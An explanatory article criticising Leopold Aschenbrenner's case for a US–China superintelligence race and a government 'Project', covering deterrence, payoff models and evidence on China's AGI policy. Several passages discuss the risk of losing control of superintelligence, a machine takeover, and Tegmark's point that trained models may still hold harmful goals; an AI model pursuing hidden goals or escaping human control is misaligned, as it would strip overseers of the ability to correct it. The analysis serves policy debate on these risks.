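# Criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner's US–China AI Race Argument and Manhattan Project Proposal

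## What Aschenbrenner argued about China and a government AGI project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about the coming decade of artificial intelligence. He forecast AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people) by about 2027. AI systems would then automate AI research, setting off a period of very rapid progress called an intelligence explosion. By 2030 this would have produced superintelligence, AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He concluded that the United States has to reach superintelligence before China, and that a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, will and should build it. Critics answer that thinking this way makes a dangerous race more likely, and that he misreads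 China and gives up on international agreement too soon.

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He later founded an investment fund that bets on his forecasts and shares his essay's name, Situational Awareness. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, therefore warned readers that he was "not a disinterested party". He was writing for governments as well as investors. Fortune (2025) likened the essay to the "Long Telegram", the 1946 dispatch in which the American diplomat George Kennan warned Washington of the Soviet threat.

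### The argument about China

The case in *Situational Awareness* for beating China runs through five premises.

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks; Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the difference down to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Billions of automated scientists could open a gap like that very fast, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might count for as much. Nuclear weapons would not save the side that was behind, because better sensors could find its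 submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers.

2. China can compete, although American labs were well ahead in 2024. His recipe for how is "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he reckoned Huawei's version only two to three times worse value for money. The largest training cluster would need 100 gigawatts of power, and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the whole United States possesses. Better algorithms might be worth a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger to the American side. But he thought security at the labs so poor that Chinese spies could take the algorithms, or later the finished model.

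3. If the Chinese Communist Party won, its dictatorship could become permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who might turn on them. A ruler with superintelligence could replace both with obedient machines and have AI examine every citizen for dissent. Aschenbrenner grants that he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad. He thinks the history of such regimes too bad to rely on that.

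4. Only a healthy lead, which he puts at about two years for the United States and its allies, leaves time for safety. With two years in hand, the leader could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that it could still control its systems. With two months in hand it would not dare.

5. So the United States must lead, and once it is clearly going to win it should offer China and other rivals a deal. They would accept safety rules and a ban on superintelligence projects of their own, in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. A safety treaty before that point strikes him as "fanciful", because a party could too easily break out of it.

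The Gulf War figures support only part of the first premise. They show what happens to an army whose technology is two or three decades behind. Whether a lead of a year or two in AI would produce such a gap depends on how fast the intelligence explosion goes and how fast factories can turn its discoveries into weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the claim about defeating a nuclear power rests on technology that nobody has built. Aschenbrenner mentions "the many frictions that could slow things down" but does not elaborate. The second premise is also conditional. He describes what China could do "if and when" the Party decides that AGI matters, then recommends planning as though it will.

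### The Project

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner describes how a government AGI effort, which he calls The Project, might come about. He compares it to the spring of 2020, when the United States went within weeks from ignoring Covid to shutting down and appropriating more than a tenth of its GDP. He expects a similar shift on AI. A model might help novices make bioweapons, or investigators might find Chinese spies inside the labs, and officials would start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money.

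He then expects an arrangement some way short of nationalization, though he does not rule nationalization out. In his scenario, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. They deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries join under an arrangement modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time. Private companies would pursue civilian uses once the danger had passed. He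 expects all this to get under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner makes a forecast and a recommendation, and critics attack both. He predicts that The Project will happen whether or not anyone in San Francisco likes it, and insists that this "descriptive" claim is his main one. He also recommends The Project as "the only sane one" of the available options, for reasons that don't depend on the forecast. He argues that no company can protect its models against the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. He also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in existence, whereas the American state has courts, a legislature and generals who refuse illegal orders. Finally, he argues that competing start-ups would find it hard to slow down together when it mattered. Even so, he is "not confident" that a government project would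 cope.

Aschenbrenner's claim that the government will take over AI is separate from his claim that it should, since a government could take over and make matters worse, or leave AI to companies when it ought to have stepped in. He connects the two claims at one point in the chapter, where he writes that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better". This advice depends on the forecast, so it gives no reason for haste to someone who doubts that Washington will take over anyway. Officials who followed the advice would also be making the forecast come true.

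In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, a passage that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes. The similarity does not show that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it to the others, told Axios that he had urged them to assume China could surprise the United States at any time with how advanced it was. He was vague about the program. He said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan and Apollo programs had, and that the commission "sort of left that to the executive branch". When Axios raised the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken agreed that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had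 the capability than the Chinese government.

### Whether a government project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner argues that the national security state will take charge of AI because AI will grow explosively, give great power to those who have it, and become essential to armies. Someone could have used much the same reasoning to predict a Manhattan Project for electricity, which also fits that description. Every tank and missile needs electricity, as does every factory that makes them, yet private firms developed most of it in the open and still produce much of it. Steel, explosives and computing have a similar history. Governments buy these things but often aren't the largest customer.

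The government can guard the last few steps of making a weapon and leave the rest of the industry alone because secrecy is easier to maintain at the end of a production process than at the beginning. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the state oversees nearly the whole production chain.

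Much depends on whether a trained AI model is militarily useful by itself, like a bomb, or only after someone adds secret data, tools and procedures. In the second case, the Pentagon can buy the model and keep its additions secret. Aschenbrenner's own account of the models of 2024 suggests the second case. He called them "hobbled" and noted that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems on a test of real software engineering by itself, and 14% to 23% with agent software built around it.

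A good reply is that a trained model, unlike a power grid, is a file that can be stolen, and a thief who copies it gets the result of an enormously expensive training run. The agent software around it has been cheap to build by comparison. Building the giant cluster of chips is the hard step and is difficult to hide, rather like enriching uranium. The nuclear comparison gets better as models become able to do more without help.

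That seems a strong argument for the government guarding models and data centers, but it is a weaker argument that the government will direct the research, since a state can demand tight security from a private supplier, as it does from the firms that build its bombers. Officials might also recognize the stakes too late. If several companies and countries already have capable models by then, seizing one lab would not put anyone in control.

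If a defense-contractor relationship like Boeing's with the Pentagon counts as The Project, then the government is partly a customer, and it is hard to say what would prove Aschenbrenner wrong. His forecast differs from ordinary procurement because it includes a merger of the labs, a secure site and a government chain of command over the research.

### The forecast in December 2026

None of those has happened, which does not refute him because his window runs to 2028, but Washington's measures so far are much lighter. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating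 ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centers, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31. Each also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed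 out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Aschenbrenner cited the labs' voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 as a hint of how a "voluntary" merger might happen. The 2026 accord looks like another round of those commitments. However, the task force is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, which is one detail in Aschenbrenner's favor.

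Competition with China has so far given President Trump a reason to keep his distance from the AI labs, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to draw the government in. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on the most advanced models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Fortune (2026) reported that he later signed the order without a ceremony. Like Aschenbrenner, he has shown little interest in an early bargain with Beijing. Around the time of the accord he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

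The Pentagon came closer to forcing a company to cooperate on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make companies put government contracts first. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth gave it until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the legality of such an order depends on exactly what the government demands, and that ambiguities in the statute could help either side. According to *Pentagon Threatens Defense Production Act on AI Companies*, a short summary on the trade site AI Productivity, the Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and offered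 OpenAI a similar contract.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* names the same act as a possible legal route to a single government-run AGI project, so Hegseth wanted to use a power that The Project might well need. His purpose was smaller, though. He wanted an existing product on the Pentagon's terms, and the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, with no proposal to take over the research. The episode is also awkward for Aschenbrenner's recommendation, because he trusts the government's chain of command over a chief executive's judgment, and here it was the chief executive who insisted on limits.

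Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and money have been more accurate than his forecast about Washington. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, who credits him with predicting AI spending on the scale of the American defense budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and AI that beats people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. On November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner told his investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, two years sooner than he had predicted in 2024. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*, he also reported in that letter that his fund lost 65% in the third quarter, though it was still up 88.5% for the year through September. He now believes AI is already speeding up AI research and expects about three years of progress at the 2024 pace in 2027 alone,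 according to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a summary for Tencent News. The fund's largest private holding is Anthropic, one of the labs that The Project would presumably absorb.

The earlier date leaves very little time for The Project. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wanted the government to step in a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, so that it could secure the labs, bring officials up to speed and build a working merged lab. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, a project launched at the late end of his window would start that same year.

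## Strategic arguments that a race would defeat its own purpose

Aschenbrenner assumes that a race to superintelligence would have a winner, and that racing would make the winner safer. Several critics accept most of his claims about the technology but argue that a race would leave the United States worse off than if nobody had raced.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, October 2024), he called the contest to build AGI a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would end up no better off than the loser. He argues that if the West tries to build AGI first, China will almost certainly do the same, and the pressure of a close rival will lead both to cut corners on safety. AGI would then arrive before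 anyone knows how to control it, and both sides would lose power to a machine as soon as either built it.

The essay mainly attacks Dario Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for promoting an "entente". In Amodei's version, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. Tegmark names Aschenbrenner only twice, once for his forecast of AGI by 2027 and once among those "pushing the 'entente' strategy". A month later, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) made the same charge against the congressional commission's proposal, without mentioning Aschenbrenner. The argument still applies to him, since he also wants a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI first.

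Tegmark's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it. If that is true, building AGI is a disaster even for a country with no rival. If control is difficult but possible, the race matters more, because it leaves less time to learn how to control AGI. Tegmark points out that researchers have mostly trained language models not to say harmful things, and that the models may still have harmful goals. He also challenges anyone to publish a plan for controlling the systems he expects, which combine language models with memory, databases and other tools. Otherwise, he relies on his own judgment after working on AI safety since 2017.

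These are good reasons to worry, but they do not show that control will fail. In his November statement, Tegmark accused the commission of "scientific fraud" and wrote that the leading experts agree there is no way to control such a system. That overstates the agreement. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also oppose a race, but they describe experts as divided on how hard control will be. Tegmark himself says in *The Hopium Wars* that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could take over and merely predict that they will not lose control of it.

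In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain more carefully why haste is dangerous. They quote Aschenbrenner as capturing the essence of the view they oppose. If a race doubles the speed of AI progress, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much of their work also consists of tests meant to show when a developer should stop, and these are of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping. Supporters of racing reply that more capable AI systems will be better at safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may help with technical problems, but argue that laws and treaties will still take time to negotiate.

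The behavior of AI companies is mixed evidence that competition weakens safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development, a decision that critics cited in a November statement against the company, according to The Next Web. OpenAI, under similar commercial pressure, shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. Both companies compete with other American labs for customers and investors, so neither decision shows how rivalry with China affects safety. Aschenbrenner could use the Anthropic case to support his proposal, because merging the labs would end the commercial race among them, though not the race with China.

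### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, argue against racing from the premises used to support it. The first premise, for which they quote Aschenbrenner, is that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They conclude that anyone who believes both should expect a race to bring war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

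War could break out before anyone finished building superintelligence. Superintelligence might let the United States disable China's nuclear forces, which would leave China at its mercy. Chinese leaders who saw this coming might attack American data centers and chip factories first, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear weapon, and gamble that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways such an attack might be avoided. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its power use would be conspicuous, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

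Katzke and Futerman too quickly dismiss the possibility that China does not yet see the importance of superintelligence. China could ignore it today and recognize its importance in three years, and Aschenbrenner wants the United States to prepare for that. It is also uncertain whether a country that fell behind would start a war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which such countries regularly attacked the leader, but the players did not have to risk their own cities. Real leaders would be attacking a nuclear power based on a guess about what an unfinished AI system could do.

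The argument about loss of control is stronger. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for rivals to catch up or interfere. Such rapid improvement would also leave researchers less time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. If its makers lost control of a system able to defeat every army, it would threaten them too.

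A race could damage democracy even if the technology worked perfectly. Whoever commanded a system that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat the American army, and could ignore Congress and the courts. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" and on generals who refuse illegal orders. But the danger he sees in China, a ruler with obedient machines for soldiers, would exist in America too. He can fairly answer that the head of a private company would be no safer with the same power, but that is a reason to prefer The Project to a private company, not a reason to race.

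### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think these dangers turn the contest into a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint is then stable as long as each country is confident enough that the other will also hold back. A race would be inevitable in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

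They also show how a rational government could conclude that it should race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control it. It estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a machine takeover. Racing then carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and restraint a 20% risk, so the United States races. If an agreement cut the risk of China building superintelligence to below 10%, restraint would be the safer choice.

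A slightly fuller example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the chance of control. Mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side, winning with control +10, a controlled win by the rival −50, and loss of control by either side −100. A side that races alone keeps control with probability 0.8. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and haste lowers the chance of control to 0.7.

- Racing alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12.
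- Holding back while the rival races is worth 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−100) = −60.
- Mutual racing is worth 0.35 × 10 + 0.35 × (−50) + 0.3 × (−100) = −44 to each side.

Each side does better by matching what it expects the other to do. Holding back yields 0 rather than −12 if the other side holds back, and racing yields −44 rather than −60 if the other side races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, so this is a trust dilemma. The next case raises a lone racer's chance of control to 0.95 and changes nothing else.

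| What happens | Value to you if a lone racer's chance of control is 0.8 | Value to you if it is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 0 | 0 |
| You race and your rival holds back | −12 | +4.5 |
| You hold back and your rival races | −60 | −52.5 |
| Both sides race | −44 | −44 |

With these payoffs, once the control probability exceeds about 0.91, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust becomes fragile well below that threshold. At 0.8, a side should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below 43%, but at 0.9 that chance must be below about 8%.

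Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but their trust dilemma depends on that likelihood unless the other dangers are large enough. They could be. If racing alone with a 95% chance of keeping control also carried a 5% chance of a war as bad as losing control, its value would fall from +4.5 to about −0.7, and restraint would again be the best response to restraint. To favor racing, someone like Aschenbrenner who expects to keep control therefore also has to believe that China would almost certainly not attack.

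Tegmark's view amounts to setting the chance of control close to zero. Every outcome except mutual restraint is then worth about −100. He quotes the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play", but a country that holds back while its rival races also gets about −100, so even on his view, American restraint is enough only if China holds back too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, which they take to be how supporters of racing see the situation. A lone racer gets 4, each side gets 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from mutual racing, and a side that holds back against a racer gets 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead might not bring domination. Racing alone is now worth as much as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a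 country with any doubt about its rival would still race, since it loses nothing by racing if the rival holds back and gains a point if the rival races. Their argument therefore depends on their further claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. This is plausible, because Beijing would infer from an American crash program that Washington thinks there is a race to win.

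Other modelers choose different payoffs and get different answers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China gives the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. None of these games can show how controllable superintelligence will be, because the modeler has to assume that before working out who races.

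### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known alternative to a Manhattan Project relies on sabotage to keep the peace. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They reject the commission's proposal because, in their view, it wrongly "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Nolan, 2025: *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*).

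"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium and calls for the United States to stay competitive in AI while keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors. To prevent a bid for dominance, it relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival close to superintelligence would first sabotage the project in secret, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the rival's data centers. The expectation of this response should deter every government from seeking dominance.

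A state may not know when to attack a rival's AI project. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. China would have to decide which of many small advances justified risking war. The attack might fail, since the United States could rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere, and it might provoke severe retaliation. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

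Defenders of the strategy suggest fully autonomous AI research as the red line. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* identifies it as the most plausible path to dominance and distinguishes it from research in which AI merely assists. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that such an effort would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. This red line is clearer than "superintelligence", but a lab can hand its research over to AI gradually, and a spy would find it hard to tell a lab where AI does most of the research from one where it does all of it.

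Doubts about deterrence partly support Aschenbrenner's argument. If China could not tell when to strike or whether a strike would work, The Project might be safer than Hendrycks and his coauthors suppose. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its data centers, conceals its progress and threatens massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated system of sabotage.

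Hardening also has a drawback, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, missiles are the only threat left. If The Project's site kept spies out, China could no longer steal the model or secretly sabotage the work, so it would have to accept American dominance, make a deal or bomb the site. A single site would also be easier to bomb than several companies spread across the country.

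Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to avoid both an all-out race and the need for preventive attacks. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, much as some Cold War developments stabilized the nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive a rival getting AGI first has less reason to panic.

### What a two-year lead would buy

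Aschenbrenner's best reply to these critics is that a healthy lead would give the United States time for a six-month pause. He too wants to avoid a race in which neither side dares to slow down. In the worked example, a healthy lead might raise the chance of control from 0.8 to 0.95. This is a good reply to Tegmark's claim that racers will cut corners, since a country that is far ahead has less need to. On this view, slowing down before China has agreed to anything would lose the time that safety needs.

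But this argument depends on the US having a lead. Hendrycks told Lawfare, a site on national security law, that neither country can assume it will have a substantial lead over the other. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind in 2025, so a six-month pause would use up the entire lead. Theft of the model could erase even a longer lead in a day. Aschenbrenner also does not show that six months would be enough. Nobody yet knows how much work it takes to make superintelligence controllable, and if the leading country found a serious problem in the sixth month, it would be under pressure to continue anyway.

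A large lead also brings back the danger of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would hold back from attacking if it thought it had a good chance of winning the race. A lead long enough for safety would remove that chance. China might not notice how far behind it was, or might not dare to attack, but Aschenbrenner would need one of these to be true for the whole two years.

*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) reprints in full a comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who asked "the arms race people" what happens next if all goes well and the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. Gwern did not name Aschenbrenner. Once America shows off its AGI, Gwern expects China to declare an emergency and start a crash program, with the advantage of knowing that AGI is possible. The United States could then hack the Chinese labs, ask the United Nations to approve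 air strikes, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and then lose its monopoly. Gwern does not count asking the AGIs for a better idea as a plan if the only plans that would work are ones the government is unwilling to carry out.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country strong enough to break it. AI Frontiers doubts that any great power would accept this, and argues that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use. If China refused the deal, the United States would have to use force or let its lead run out. Aschenbrenner would not count on the goodwill of a victorious China, and he gives Beijing little reason to trust the United States in the same position.

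If six months of the two-year lead go to safety, eighteen remain for bargaining with China and building the weapons and sensors that could defeat a nuclear power. Eighteen months might be plenty during a very fast intelligence explosion, but six months would then be little time to understand systems that had changed beyond recognition. If progress were slower, six months of safety work would achieve more, but eighteen months might not be enough to make China's nuclear weapons useless.

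## What the evidence shows about China's aims and capabilities

In a trust dilemma, whether the United States should hold back depends on how likely China is to race. Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once its leaders grasped what AGI meant, but he did not say it was already doing so in 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, he compared writing China off to writing Google off in late 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Google had not yet focused on AI, but it was a serious competitor a year and a half later. China's wish to win a race and its ability to win one need separate evidence, since a country can stay close behind the leader without racing.

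Few China specialists seem to have answered Aschenbrenner by name. Jeffrey Ding disagrees with Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, has replied to American officials and technology executives. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* does name Aschenbrenner and suggests that he crudely likens the Chinese Communist Party to the Soviet Union. Its author thinks China cares about its own security and territory and has little interest in dominating the world, but admits to not being an expert. The specialists mostly rebut the claim that China is already racing, which others made more boldly than Aschenbrenner did.

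### The case that China is not racing

Jacob Helberg, a member of the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Garrison Lovely writes that he found no evidence for this in the commission's report. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommend that the United States build it. Lovely also examined the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its target for the size of the industry was 1 trillion yuan, only slightly more than market forecasters expected. Lovely shows that the commission published no grounds for saying that China is racing, which damages the case for such a large project, though he does not claim that China is not racing.

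In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate about the evidence between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. Much of the debate is about the meaning of 通用人工智能, a Chinese term for either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for developing 通用人工智能 in 2023. The Skeptic points out that the Party newspaper *People's Daily* soon explained the term in the second, more modest sense. The industry ministry then put it on a funding list with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects on that list aimed for data centers with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

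Alibaba had also invested far less in the start-up Moonshot ($1 billion) than Microsoft had in OpenAI ($14 billion). The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but meant it for a range of uses, from robots to new materials. The Believer answers that American export controls kept Chinese companies from building bigger clusters. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips each, but spread them across small data centers that were often half idle.

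ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy, but acknowledged that the success of the Chinese lab DeepSeek had created some momentum. The scattering of China's chips does not by itself prove that the government is indifferent to AGI, but it is better evidence than any speech, because leaving the chips scattered would set back a government determined to build AGI.

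Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke likewise wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that American companies were racing one another while using China as the justification. Official policy has since concentrated on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan, which aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at Davos in 2026 that the plan does not mention AGI or chips, but that the government understands the importance of both, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. In September 2026, VandeHei still found Chinese officials preoccupied with adoption and state control (*Inside China's mind on AI*).

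A country that puts adoption first may still be competing. Ding argues in ChinAI that AI will change national power only as organizations across the economy and the military adjust to it, which could take ten years or more. If Ding is right, China may be focusing on the more important part of the competition. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could do much of the adjusting itself.

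### The case that China wants AGI

Matthew Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that the Party wants both AI adoption and AGI and doesn't have to choose between them. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research would give China its own AGI. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. In 2023 the city announced measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and in 2025 Shanghai started a program covering several kinds of AGI research, from robots to brain-inspired systems.

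Those programs make it hard to argue that Chinese officials have no interest in AGI. Johnson's reading of national policy is less well supported. He writes that the AI+ plan "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but Gong says the plan never mentions AGI. Johnson also cites a June 2025 industry ministry meeting as evidence that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the passage he quotes is about "general large models", the kind of system behind any chatbot.

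Both sides cite the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. Johnson quotes Xi Jinping's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and reads it as a tacit endorsement of AGI. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, quotes the state television headline about an "application-oriented approach" and concludes that China prefers adoption. Xi could easily have meant both remarks, and neither mentions AGI.

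The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is better evidence for Johnson than anything he had in 2025. It calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that the plan lists general-purpose large models separately, so the term can't be read as just another name for them. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and exploring pathways to AGI is far short of racing to build it. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" means believing that AGI is coming soon and will transform the world.

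Qian attributes the enthusiasm to scientists and companies, who present their AGI research as a contribution to AI+ and have gradually gained influence with China's top leaders. Many of them think AGI will need a body. An AI model would perceive its surroundings, predict what its actions would do, act through a robot, and learn from the results. This is slower than having AI write the code for its own successor, the route American labs favor, but it suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian expects that if Beijing did decide to race, it would aim for something different from the software superintelligence American labs imagine.

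Qian also warns that Chinese labs may automate AI research without calling it a path to AGI. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI that builds better AI. Qian does not think they were hiding anything, since such automation is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. This complicates both sides' arguments, because China could get close to an intelligence explosion without its leaders having decided to pursue one.

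The term "AGI" can also make Chinese interest in AGI look greater than it is. Qian, in *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, examined a popular Chinese website called "Way to AGI" and found that it mostly taught people how to make money from AI tools. Only three of its 129 recommended foreign sources focused on AGI.

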